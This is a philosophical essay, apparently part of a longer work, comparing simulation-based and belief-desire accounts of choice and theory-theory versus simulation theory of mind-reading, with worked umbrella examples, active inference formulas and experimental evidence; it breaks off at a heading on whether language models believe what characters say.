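People who are better at imagining the future don't seem to be more patient, though we might expect them to be if people normally choose by imagining it. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* reports no relation between discounting and the ability to imagine future events, though the order of the tasks may have hidden one. In *The Vivid Present*, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2017) found that people with stronger visual imagery discounted future rewards more steeply, meaning they were less patient.

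*Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a review, reports some possible explanations for the finding and calls for a replication. Good visualisers might picture the immediate reward especially well, or picturing a goal might reduce the motivation to pursue it. If the first explanation is right, the finding fits scenario simulation, which involves imagining both options, and counts only against the assumption that vivid imagery favours the later one.

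Prompting may also affect patience. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* notes that the same person can discount much more or less steeply depending on the context and what she is thinking about. So someone with strong imagery might become more patient if told to picture next month, but less patient if left to picture the money in her hand.

People with aphantasia could help settle how much mental images matter. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes research on their memory, spatial imagery and ability to imagine the future, but there is little direct evidence about how they choose. If they choose between delayed rewards as other people do, which seems likely, that finding would add to the difficulty they already pose for Sripada. It wouldn't count against scenario simulation in general, because someone can work out what an option would lead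 to without picturing it.

They might also respond differently from other people to instructions. If asking them to imagine a holiday made them as patient as it makes everyone else, images would not be the cause of the increased patience in those experiments.

### Choosing in a hurry

Someone who chooses by simulation can run fewer simulations when she is rushed. If Ana has time for only one, she will leave her umbrella at home 60% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. If she relies on stored values instead, hurrying should cause few extra mistakes, because looking them up is quick. She might also simulate when she has time and use stored values when she doesn't. She would then make fewer mistakes in a hurry than the table of simulated mornings predicts, at least in familiar situations.

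Existing evidence about decision time neither supports nor refutes this. In Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment, people who took longer were more likely to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. The extra time may have changed their minds, but people who are torn between two answers also tend to take longer. Healthy people also take longer to choose between items they value almost equally, but this is little evidence for either account. Simulating until one option is clearly ahead would take longer when the options are close, and so would weighing one's beliefs about them.

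Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering, and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario and different ways of describing it. The order and framing effects were no smaller for these participants. The delay should have reduced the effects if they came from running too few simulations, but not if the wording had already biased what participants imagined, since further simulations would have shared the bias. The result is equally compatible with the view that participants imagined nothing and the wording changed which of their desires seemed most important.

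## Is simulation a rival to belief and desire, or the way they work?

Many choices fit both accounts equally well. We would expect this if people act on their beliefs and desires by simulating, but the two accounts could be related in other ways.

| Relation | What its holder must accept | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | One part of the simulation does the job of belief and another does the job of desire | Parts that don't behave like a person's beliefs and desires |
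| Supplement | Beliefs and desires drive choice, but simulation contributes something they can't | Choices that are just as good without it |
| Division | Some actions come from simulation, others from belief and desire | No independent way to tell which actions are which |
| Replacement | Nothing does the job of belief or of desire | Any part that does either job |

### Who holds which view

Nanay leaves belief-desire psychology a role in decision-making, though his attack on it sounds like a call to replace it. When readers discussed his article on The Brains Blog, he agreed that decision-making has no single mechanism. He holds that people make many decisions, including most of those that really matter, by comparing imagined outcomes. He adds that people often combine the two mechanisms by using the result of such a comparison in ordinary belief-desire reasoning.

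Dividing actions between the two accounts tells us little unless we can say in advance which actions belong to which. A decision's importance isn't a good guide, since choosing a mortgage matters a great deal and people can do it with a spreadsheet. One reader raised the ancient story of Chrysippus's dog, which follows a scent to a crossroads, sniffs every path but one, finds nothing, and runs down the last path without sniffing it. The dog seems to have reasoned by elimination, but Nanay would explain its choice by a pleasant or unpleasant mental image, and the dog would run the same way in either case.

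Other philosophers have used imagination to explain bias and superstition. *Overactive and underactive imagination* cites Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who holds that implicit biases are unconscious imaginings, and Anna Ichino, who argues that superstitious attitudes work more like imagining than like belief. If they are right, belief explains less of what people do, but scenario simulation explains no more than before. A man can avoid black cats because he imagines that they bring bad luck, without comparing simulations of what would happen if he met one and if he didn't.

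Van Leeuwen mostly argues that simulation supplements belief and desire. His example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the 2011 tsunami flooded the backup generators in the basement. Suppose the designers had worked out an exact probability for every danger they had thought of. If a flooded basement wasn't among those dangers, it couldn't have affected their decision. Van Leeuwen concludes that people must imagine possible states of the world, as well as possible actions, before they can weigh them.

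Defenders of the standard account can accept this, because the expected-utility formula was never meant to supply the possibilities. *Believing Where the Action Is*, a reply to Van Leeuwen's work on pretence, also accepts that mental imagery helps guide pretenders, but argues that imagery adds to belief-based explanations and can't replace them.

Van Leeuwen goes further. He thinks imagining can do what a belief would normally do, but only in make-believe, which people expect to be brief, to start and stop with a signal, and to let some things stand for others. On the New York subway, he saw a woman turn a page of her magazine, find a picture of Sean Connery, and kiss it. He thinks she wanted to kiss Connery, and that imagining he was there took the place of a belief. She gave no signal, so he treats the kiss as spontaneous make-believe that lasted less than two seconds. But if we count any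 action that comes from imagining as make-believe, we can no longer use the restriction to predict when such actions will occur. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* argues that belief mediation is still a problem for every recent view on which imagination motivates action.

The philosopher Paul Churchland is the best-known defender of replacement. In 1981 he argued that common-sense psychology is a theory and that it is probably false, because it had hardly changed since the ancient Greeks and explained little about sleep, learning or mental illness. He expected neuroscience to replace it, along with belief and desire, a view called eliminativism. The gaps he lists show that the theory is incomplete, but it could still be right about why people carry umbrellas. His argument also doesn't depend on simulation, which would support it only if simulation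 worked without anything like belief and desire.

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater makes a narrower claim, that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires to consult when they act. He thinks the brain improvises them on demand, guided by what it has improvised before. Some of his evidence comes from experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, and many people explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. They clearly made up these explanations on the spot, but they did so after choosing, so the experiment doesn't rule out that lasting beliefs or desires guided the choice itself.

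Chater argues that people have beliefs and desires when they act, but not beforehand. This is a problem for the implementation view too.

### Does Ana believe it before she imagines it?

The implementation view has some initial support, because the generator and the evaluator seem to have the directions of fit of belief and desire. If Ana's generator produces dry mornings when it usually rains, the generator is wrong, as a belief would be. If her evaluator gives a wet walk a low value and she gets wet anyway, the evaluator isn't wrong, just as a desire to stay dry wouldn't be.

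But we usually think people have beliefs before anyone asks about them. Suppose a colleague asks Ana whether her umbrella would fit in her desk drawer. She has never considered this. She pictures the umbrella and the drawer, and says no. Did she already believe a minute earlier that it wouldn't fit?

Junker contrasts two theories of belief that seem to give different answers. According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content and to be related to it in the right way. Ana had representations of her umbrella and her drawer, but perhaps none of the umbrella not fitting in the drawer. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as if it were true. Ana was disposed to say no, which suggests she had the belief all along.

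Even a dispositionalist should hesitate, though, because being disposed to *form* a belief when asked is different from already having it. Suppose Ana had arrived that morning thinking about a meeting and tried to push the umbrella into the drawer. Someone who already believed it wouldn't fit probably wouldn't have tried, although Gendler's search for her wallet shows that people sometimes act against what they believe.

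The generator therefore lets Ana produce beliefs when she needs them, which is less than already having them. Often this is enough, because she has the belief by the time she acts. It isn't enough when an explanation requires a state that lasts, as with Fodor's flight to Arizona.

Randomness makes it even harder to say what Ana believes. Suppose her generator produces rain four times in ten, and she imagines three mornings whenever she thinks about the weather. If she judges the chance of rain by the fraction of those mornings that are wet, she will say 0 about 22% of the time, one third 43% of the time, two thirds 29% of the time and 1 the remaining 6%. Her answers average 0.4, although she can't give 0.4 as an answer when she imagines only three mornings.

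The generator's 0.4 explains how often Ana takes her umbrella over a year, but not why she left it at home on Tuesday, when all three mornings she imagined were dry. On the standard account, a single belief can explain both the habit and the choice. If Ana simulates, a lasting state explains the habit and a brief one explains the choice. Someone who thinks simulation implements belief and desire can call either state her belief, but has to say which.

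### Desires that change with the picture

Simulation raises a similar question about desire, which we expect to last from one choice to the next. How much Ana dislikes getting wet may depend on how she happens to picture it. Suppose she counts getting wet as a loss of 2 half the time and 8 the other half, and gives rain a probability of 0.4. Carrying the umbrella is still a loss of 1.

| How bad getting wet seems | Expected loss without the umbrella | What she does |
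|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | Leaves it |
| 8 | 3.2 | Takes it |
| 5, the average | 2 | Would take it |

If she always used the average, she would take the umbrella every day, but in fact she takes it only half the time.

If getting wet seems a small loss to her throughout a warm morning, and she also leaves her boots at home and walks through puddles, we can say that she minds getting wet less when it is warm. This helps us predict what else she will do. But if the value she places on getting wet changes each time she pictures the walk and affects nothing else, "she didn't mind getting wet" explains that one choice without helping us predict others. So the implementation view is informative only if the evaluator is fairly stable or changes in ways we can predict.

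### Desires as predictions

Supporters of predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, have questioned whether a mind needs desires. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and tries to reduce prediction error, the difference between its predictions and the signals it receives. It can do this by changing the prediction or by moving the body so that the prediction comes true. Its response depends on precision, roughly how much confidence it gives to the prediction and to the incoming signals.

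On this theory, your brain raises your arm by predicting the sensations that a raised arm would produce. Your arm is still down, so the prediction differs from what you sense. If the prediction is precise enough to resist revision, reflexes remove this error by lifting the arm.

Critics ask why a creature that only wants to avoid prediction errors doesn't find a dark room and stay there, where its predictions of darkness would always be right. One answer is that the creature also predicts a full stomach, and doesn't revise that prediction when it gets hungry, so it can correct the error only by going out to eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) call this version of the theory "optimistic" because the creature predicts what would be good for it.

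The philosopher Andy Clark reinterpreted desire along these lines in 2020. As Junker and colleagues describe his view, a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and its strength depends on its precision relative to other predictions. On this view, a single kind of state functions as both belief and desire.

They draw one objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose a woman's brain gets her to drink by predicting that she drinks tap water when she is thirsty. The prediction has to persist through long periods when she is thirsty and not drinking, or she would revise it and stay thirsty. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, she should give it up at once. The prediction could include an exception for contamination, but it would need countless others. If she has separate beliefs and desires, she can learn that the water is unsafe and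 start to prefer bottled water, without changing her other beliefs.

Junker and his co-authors also argue that the optimistic version can't explain how a donkey chooses between two equally attractive bales of hay, since the two predictions would be equally precise. This is less convincing, because random activity in the donkey's nervous system could determine the choice. They reply that the options would then no longer be equivalent, but the donkey can value the bales equally even if chance determines which one it chooses.

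### Where preferences enter

In 2015, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues described a version of predictive processing that looks ahead. The agent considers several policies, or courses of action, predicts what it would observe under each, and gives each a score called its expected free energy. The lower the score, the more likely it is to choose that policy. The score for a policy *π* is the sum of a goal term, called risk, and an information term, called ambiguity:

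$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o\mid C)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

In the first term, *Q(o | π)* is how likely the agent thinks each observation *o* would be under the policy. *P(o | C)* is how likely each would be if things went as the agent prefers. *D_KL* measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, and is zero when they match. The second term measures how uncertain the agent would be about what it would observe even if it knew the state of the world, *s*. When this uncertainty is high, the agent can learn little about the state from its observations.

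Suppose Ana's preferences give "dry" a probability of 0.9 and "wet" a probability of 0.1, and that carrying the umbrella is no bother. With the umbrella she expects to be dry for certain, and without it she has a 0.4 chance of getting wet. The risk terms are:

$$\text{Umbrella: } \ln\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 0.11 \qquad \text{No umbrella: } 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx 0.31$$

She can easily tell whether she is wet, so there is no ambiguity to add. If we reverse her preferences and leave her beliefs about the weather alone, the better option changes too:

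| Ana's preferences | Umbrella | No umbrella | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry 0.9, wet 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.31 | Umbrella |
| Dry 0.1, wet 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.75 | No umbrella |

The information term matters when Ana is lost. Suppose she is equally likely to be at either of two junctions, each with its own signpost, and has no preference about which sign she sees. In clear weather, she will read the sign correctly. In thick fog, she is equally likely to read either name at either junction. The risk is zero in both cases, but the fog adds an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69. She will therefore tend to wait until the fog lifts and she can learn from the sign where she is.

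The goal term differs from an ordinary desire to stay dry. A policy that left Ana wet exactly one day in ten would match her preferences perfectly and score 0, which is better than the 0.11 for never getting wet. A modeller can reduce this effect by giving "dry" a probability closer to 1.

An agent of this kind chooses by simulating scenarios, and the usual models represent its beliefs and desires separately. Table A records what the agent expects to observe in each state, table B records how its actions change the state, and table C records what it prefers. Junker and his co-authors imagine an agent that prefers to see red but only ever finds blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red, much as a person can expect rain and want sunshine.

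Keeping preferences in a separate table isn't enough to make them desires. In simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues, agents learned to prefer whatever they observed most often. If they met obstacles more often than the goal, they came to seek them out. Junker and his co-authors compare such an agent to a visitor who orders at random in a village restaurant, notices that she has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that she must like it, and orders it for the rest of her life. She ends up wanting whatever she expects. An agent can want one thing while expecting another only if it can revise its preferences independently of its beliefs.

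### Fewer constructs or a fuller account

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that models of this kind don't contradict folk psychology. They held that some terms in the expected-free-energy formalism play the role of desires, because the agent acts to make the world match them. But Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston had described a preference in these models as simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter.

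Junker and his co-authors reply that "belief" is a technical term here for a probability distribution, which could have either direction of fit. Ana's preferences give "dry" a probability of 0.9, but one wet day doesn't make that probability mistaken.

Some supporters of predictive processing argue that goals and desires don't really exist. They rely on the free energy principle, according to which anything that maintains itself over time will appear to minimise free energy. But if this means only that we can *describe* such things as minimising free energy, it applies to oil drops as well as people. The principle then doesn't settle how people minimise free energy, and they might do so by having desires.

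According to Junker and his co-authors, defenders of predictive processing face a dilemma. If they use prediction as their only construct, they can't fully explain action, including how people learn that something is no longer worth wanting. To explain more, they have to accept states that work like desires. The simpler, prediction-only theory may also have less of an advantage than its supporters think. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) argue in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* that the Bayesian approach to the mind, on which predictive processing draws, is no simpler or more unifying than the alternatives.

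A similar dispute about simplicity arose over Langland-Hassan's attempt to reduce imagining to ordinary states such as belief and desire. Van Leeuwen grants that the reduction may require fewer kinds of mental state, but doesn't think this makes it the better theory, and calls it "pennywise yet pound foolish". Langland-Hassan answers this charge in *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen*.

The dilemma also assumes that having desires requires a separate construct. A functionalist would say that a desire only has to be a state with the right causal role. A prediction of a full stomach that persists when the stomach is empty and makes the person look for food passes Michael Smith's test for a desire. If Clark's theory worked, people would still have desires, and the theory would explain what those desires are made of.

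Clark has more trouble explaining how a hungry person also keeps track of the fact that her stomach is empty. A single prediction can't represent her stomach both as it is and as she wants it to be. He could say that she makes two predictions, one that changes with the evidence and one that drives her to act, but then the first functions as a belief and the second as a desire.

### What replacement would take

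To replace belief and desire, an account of action would have to explain what people do without anything that plays either role. One test for these roles is whether we can change an agent's goals and its picture of the world separately, each without changing the other. If we can, and its choices shift accordingly, something in it probably plays each role.

By this test, simulation is a poor candidate to replace belief and desire. If Ana hears that the rain has stopped, she will simulate drier mornings, but she will dislike getting wet as much as before. Putting on an expensive suit will make her mind getting wet more, without making the mornings she simulates any wetter.

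Stored values are a better candidate for a rival to belief and desire. Ana's stored value of −2 for leaving the umbrella at home depends on how often it rained and how much she minded, but it doesn't record either separately. Someone might still call it a desire to carry the umbrella, but Ana wouldn't need to represent the weather. Perhaps some habits are like this.

Stored values can't explain what someone does for the first time, as when Steve goes next door after hearing that his neighbour has spare bananas. An eliminativist would have to explain such trips without mentioning anything in Steve that tracks where things are or what he is trying to get.

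## Do we explain other people by theory or by simulating them?

When Steve knocks on his neighbour's door, she may guess that he wants a banana and has heard about her spare bunch. How she works this out is a separate question from what made Steve go there.

According to the theory-theory, we explain other people's actions by applying general knowledge about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sample law: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to take that action. Hardly anyone could state such laws, so theory-theorists treat the knowledge as tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Some think children acquire it much as scientists do, by testing guesses against evidence, while others think much of it is innate.

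On the simulation view, the neighbour uses her own mind as a model of Steve's. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) compare the two views to two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. She needs a little theory to build the model, but she doesn't need to know the laws that determine what it does in the tunnel.

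### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Alvin Goldman's version has three stages. The neighbour pretends to want a banana and to believe there are some next door. Her own decision-making system, disconnected from her muscles, then produces a decision to go next door. She recognises by introspection that this is a decision and attributes it to Steve. To explain something he has done, she tries out different beliefs and desires until she finds a pair that would have led her to do the same. If several pairs would, she prefers the one that seems most natural to her.

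Goldman's version of simulation theory therefore competes with the theory-theory but not with belief-desire explanation, since the neighbour still concludes that Steve went next door because of what he wanted and believed.

Robert Gordon thinks she can skip the introspection. On his account, she imagines *being* Steve, as an actor might, rather than imagining what she would do in his place, so "I" now refers to him. From his point of view, there are bananas next door, and that is a reason to go. Gordon thinks that in imagining this she already represents Steve's state of mind, without classifying any state as a belief. Her explanation may mention only a fact: "He came over because we had bananas."

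Someone simulating Steve can work out whether he believes there are bananas next door by asking herself, from his point of view, whether there are any. Gordon calls this an ascent routine. Peter Carruthers objects that it works at best for belief. A question about bananas may reveal whether Steve believes there are some, but it is hard to see which question about the world would reveal what he intends, fears or wonders about.

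Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that the ability to think about people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. To predict what a friend will conclude when she adds 123, 456 and 789, you can add the numbers yourself, get 1,368, and expect her to get the same. You don't need a theory of how she does arithmetic. Heal limits this method to thoughts that follow intelligibly from one another. If your friend has taken a drug, you need information about what the drug does to people, because thinking about arithmetic won't tell you.

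The difference between these versions affects Churchland's argument that belief and desire belong to a false theory. Stich and Nichols point out that our everyday explanations can't rest on a false theory if they don't rest on a theory. But this protects Goldman's version only to a limited extent, because his simulator still concludes that Steve believes something, which would be false if there were no beliefs. An explanation that cites only the bananas is less vulnerable to Churchland's argument, though it assumes that Steve somehow registered that they were there.

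### Does simulation need a theory?

Daniel Dennett suspected that simulation was really a kind of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines doing depends on what he knows about physics. He asked why imagining that he has someone else's beliefs should be any different. Goldman and Heal replied that people are much more like one another than like bridges, so one person can run the same kind of mental process as another without describing it.

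Heal later found a deeper problem. On one standard account, someone has tacit knowledge of a theory if something inside her plays the causal role of each of the theory's principles. Heal imagines a person who has a spare heart and secretly experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will respond to climbing stairs. The spare heart's size and muscle tone would affect her predictions just as the principles of a theory would. By the standard account, she therefore has a tacit theory of hearts, and someone who uses her own mind as a model has a tacit theory of minds. Heal concludes that a dispute about hidden mechanisms may be empty, and that the real issue is how the ability to think about thoughts depends on the ability to think about other things.

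Stich and Nichols draw the distinction differently, counting something as a theory only if the predictor stores it outside her own decision-making system. We could observe this difference. If the neighbour predicts Steve's decisions with the same system that makes her own, anything odd about how she decides should also appear in her predictions, whereas it may not if she uses a separate theory.

### Lottery tickets and mugs

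The best-known test depends on such oddities. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer reported selling one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some buyers chose their ticket and others received one without choosing. When she offered to buy the tickets back, the buyers who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, who predicted no significant difference between the groups. If the students were applying a theory, they could have missed the effect because their theory didn't include it. If they were simulating, their own decision-making should have produced the effect, even though they had never heard of it. Stich and Nichols call a capacity cognitively penetrable if what people know or don't know about a subject affects how well they do. They argued that theory-based prediction is penetrable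 and simulation is not, so the students' ignorance should have caused the wrong prediction only if they were using a theory.

Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students' situation made it hard for them to simulate Langer's buyers. The buyers knew only about their own ticket and had owned it for days, whereas the students heard about both groups and answered within a minute or two.

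In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues answered this objection with two further experiments. They told 30 people that they would judge the grammar of fifteen sentences and could win $30 in a lottery. Half were given a ticket and half picked one of three. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked what they would sell it for, and the effect appeared despite the short delay. The researchers then filmed an actor going through the same procedure and made two tapes, which differed only in the first two minutes. Each observer watched one tape and predicted the actor's price.

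| Average price | Ticket received | Ticket chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's buyers | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| The 30 sellers | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Prediction by 77 observers | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| The same, without predictions above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. The observers also predicted how the actor would judge each sentence, and were right 84% of the time. Nichols and colleagues find it plausible that people predict such judgements by simulation, since a speaker can ask herself whether a sentence sounds right.

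The observers clearly failed to predict the full effect, but the result is less decisive than it may seem. With the extreme answers excluded, their predictions differed in the right direction, by about a quarter of the real gap. The real gap comes from only 15 sellers in each group.

Predictors and targets might differ, but a study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler avoids this problem by having people predict their own decisions. They let people examine a mug engraved with a logo, then asked them to imagine owning it and to say what they would sell it for. Shortly afterwards, they gave each person such a mug and offered to buy it back. People asked for more than they had predicted, even though they had the right information about the situation and, presumably, the same decision-making system as a few minutes earlier.

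### The simulationists' replies

Heal denied that simulation is cognitively impenetrable. Suppose someone is predicting whether an acquaintance will accept a job. A false belief about the acquaintance's religion could give the simulation the wrong starting point. The predictor's anger about something else could change how the simulation runs. And she may ignore its result if a friend has confidently predicted that the acquaintance will accept. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), Stich and Nichols accepted this and withdrew their claim that simulation can't be penetrable. But neither they nor Heal thought such interference explained the mistakes about tickets and mugs.

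Heal's main reply is that simulation covers only rational or intelligible transitions between thoughts. Choosing a lottery ticket doesn't make it more likely to win, and owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug. So we shouldn't expect a simulation to reproduce the extra value people place on a ticket they chose or a mug they own.

Stich and Nichols think Heal stretches "rational" to fit whatever people happen to predict. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine that is delayed. Mr Crane misses his flight by thirty minutes, and Mr Tees misses his by five. 96% of people said Mr Tees would be more upset. They are probably right, but it is hard to see why his reaction is more rational than asking more for a ticket because one chose it. If the only sign that a reaction is rational enough is that people can predict it, Heal's restriction to rational reactions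 doesn't explain why they can.

They suggest keeping the restriction but dropping rationality from it. Perhaps pretend beliefs and desires engage only some of the mechanisms that real ones do. Imagining that you own a mug might let you work out where you would keep it without making you attached to it. That is plausible, but unless we can say in advance which mechanisms respond to pretence, a simulationist can explain any mistake. Stich and Nichols admit that the theory-theory has the same weakness, because its defenders can always say that the theory people use is incomplete.

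So the mistakes are good evidence against the claim that we can predict any decision by imagining the right beliefs and desires, but they don't show that people never predict decisions by simulation. Comparing individuals would be more informative. If people who ask more for tickets they chose also predict higher prices for tickets other people chose, and people who don't ask more predict no effect, that would suggest they use their own decision-making to predict other people's. Researchers would have to collect the predictions first, because people who had already set a price could generalise from it instead of simulating.

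### Where will Sally look?

Children provide another kind of evidence. In a well-known task, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look when she returns, most four-year-olds choose the basket, but three-year-olds tend to choose the box.

The basic result fits both views. A theory-theorist can say that the younger children don't yet understand that beliefs can be false, while a simulationist can say that the children imagine being in Sally's position but fail to set aside their own knowledge of where the ball is. Adults make similar egocentric errors, such as assuming that other people share their knowledge.

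Children's explanations of surprising behaviour reveal more about what they understand. In one study, three-year-olds who had predicted that a character would look in the new place then watched her look in the old one. They explained this by attributing a new desire to her, such as just wanting to look there, rather than a false belief. In *The happiness of the fish*, Saxe takes this to show that the younger children have a coherent but limited theory.

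She also argues that children apply the same theory to themselves. Daniela O'Neill and Cristina Atance showed three-year-olds a crayon box. The children said it held crayons, and they fetched paper to draw on. When the box turned out to contain candles, most said they had thought so all along. When asked why they had fetched the paper, they didn't say they had expected to find crayons. One said the paper was there on the floor.

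This is awkward for Goldman, who thinks that we understand other people by first recognising our own states. If he is right, we might expect children to explain their own actions better than anyone else's. But his account requires children to recognise their current states, whereas these children had to recall a belief they had just given up. They might have introspected that belief well while they had it.

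Simulation accounts have the most trouble explaining how young children judge what other people can infer. In experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, a child and another person saw that a container held only one kind of chocolate. The experimenter then moved one piece into a bag out of the other person's sight and told her about the move. Most four-year-olds denied that she knew what was in the bag, although they could work out a bag's contents from such information themselves. They had everything they needed to simulate her successfully, and they weren't projecting their own knowledge onto her. They seem to have relied on a rule that people know only what they have seen. A simulationist could reply that the question about knowledge prompted them to use a rule instead of simulating, but would then be conceding that children have such rules.

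Evidence from infants may favour a simpler form of simulation. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached somewhere other than where she should have believed a toy was. Goldman and Lucy Jordan suggest that infants only imagine the world as it is for the actor, without judging that she has a belief. This would explain why children pass such tests years before they can answer a question about Sally. But attempts to repeat such infant studies have had mixed results, so infants may not reliably do what the suggestion is meant to explain.

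### Working backwards from an action

Bayesian models make the observer's task more precise. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum call their approach inverse planning. A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out an action. An observer starts with the action and works out which beliefs and desires probably led to it:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{beliefs, desires}) \times P(\text{beliefs, desires})$$

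The last term is how likely the observer thought each combination of beliefs and desires was before seeing the action. The term before it is how likely someone with that combination would be to act that way. The observer multiplies the two for every combination, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an observer sees Ana take her umbrella on a clear morning. He thinks she puts the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%, and that getting wet would be a loss of either 2 or 20 for her. Carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1. Because the sky is clear, he thinks there is only a 20% chance that she expects rain. He also thinks there is a 10% chance that she hates getting wet, and assumes she takes the better option 95% of the time.

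| Ana's state | Before he sees her choice | Chance she would take the umbrella | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rain, mildly dislikes getting wet | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.171 | 57% |
| Doesn't expect rain, mildly dislikes it | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 12% |
| Expects rain, hates getting wet | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 6% |
| Doesn't expect rain, hates it | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 | 25% |

The umbrella raises his confidence that she expects rain (from 20% to 63%) and that she hates getting wet (from 10% to 31%). If he then learns that she has just heard and believed a dry forecast, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the chance that she hates getting wet rises to 68%. He can now infer more about what she wants from the same action because he knows what she believes.

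In one experiment, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. If he walks past one truck, looks round the corner at another, and comes back to the first, people tend to infer that he was hoping for a third truck that wasn't there. The model makes the same inference. Across many such scenes, it closely matched people's ratings of the student's desires, but matched their ratings of his beliefs less closely.

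That match doesn't show that people use a theory. The formula requires the observer to know how likely Ana is to take the umbrella in each state, but it doesn't specify how he finds out. He might apply a law about what people with such beliefs and desires do, or he might pretend to be in each state and see what he would decide. Baker and colleagues favoured a theory-based reading but acknowledged that a simulation account would fit their data just as well.

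### The puddle

In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) argues for simulation over theory. The brain already has a system for planning actions, so it could run that system on different inputs until one produced the observed action. A separate theory of planning would take extra resources to learn, store and use.

Gordon adds that the observer can usually leave the inputs as they are. If a woman steps aside to avoid a puddle, the observer needs only the puddle, which he would have avoided too, and doesn't have to represent it as something she believes is there. Gordon calls this agent-neutral coding, because the same representation serves for both people. If a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into the puddle, the observer has to correct the default by disconnecting the puddle from the plan he attributes to the man. False belief takes a further step, because to predict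 where Sally will look for her ball, the observer has to disconnect the fact that it has moved and suppose instead that it is still in the basket.

Gordon's account may explain why belief is harder to attribute than knowledge. He cites research suggesting that some young children and other primates can attribute knowledge but not belief, while none can do the reverse. On his account, attributing knowledge takes no extra work, because the observer can simulate the other person without changing any facts.

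But a theory-theorist can use the same default. In the formula, this means giving a high initial probability to Ana believing what the observer believes. Saxe told Gordon she agrees that people explain most everyday actions by facts and bring in mental states as corrections. Gordon replies that this default follows naturally from reusing one's own planner, whereas a theory-theorist has to add it. This is a small point in Gordon's favour.

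Gordon's argument from economy also has a weakness. Trying out many combinations of beliefs and desires takes a lot of mental effort, especially if, as Gordon thinks, the observer goes on planning his own actions with the same system. Using a few stored rules might take less. Gordon has some evidence that the two tasks share resources, since watching another person's movements can interfere with one's own, especially when the movement has a visible goal. But this may show only that people use their own motor system to follow a movement, not that they use it to work out why someone made it.

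Gordon's earlier chapter, *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, gives a better example, in which we predict whether a sprinter will run round a puddle in her lane or straight through it. Gordon doubts that anyone has a rule for this. He thinks we weigh our own wish to win against our wish to stay dry, and take into account whether it is a race or a practice run. The example shows how simulation could deal with a conflict that the observer has never considered, though a theorist could reply that general knowledge about how much people want to win would give the same answer.

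### Dividing the work

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most researchers now accept that people use both theory and simulation, but the evidence doesn't establish how much each contributes. Stich and Nichols describe one way to combine them. We might predict what someone will infer from a piece of news by reasoning from it ourselves, then predict what she will do by applying a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to decisions. This would explain why observers could predict judgements about grammar but not the price of a lottery ticket.

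Defenders of a mixed account need independent evidence about which method someone is using, and research on disgust suggests a form this evidence could take. Brain scans show that the left anterior insula responds both when people smell something foul and when they see a disgusted face. Huntington's disease can damage this mechanism. People with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, although they can still perceive faces and know what disgust is. They can also still recognise from other visual cues that someone is disgusted.

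A theory of disgust wouldn't explain why these patients have trouble with faces in particular, since they still have the relevant knowledge, and simulation alone wouldn't explain how they recognise disgust in other ways. The case for a mixed account is therefore strong for disgust. It is weaker for beliefs and desires, because nobody has found a comparable group of people who lost the ability to make a certain kind of decision and, as a result, the ability to predict it in others.

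## Does a language model believe what it says when it plays a character?

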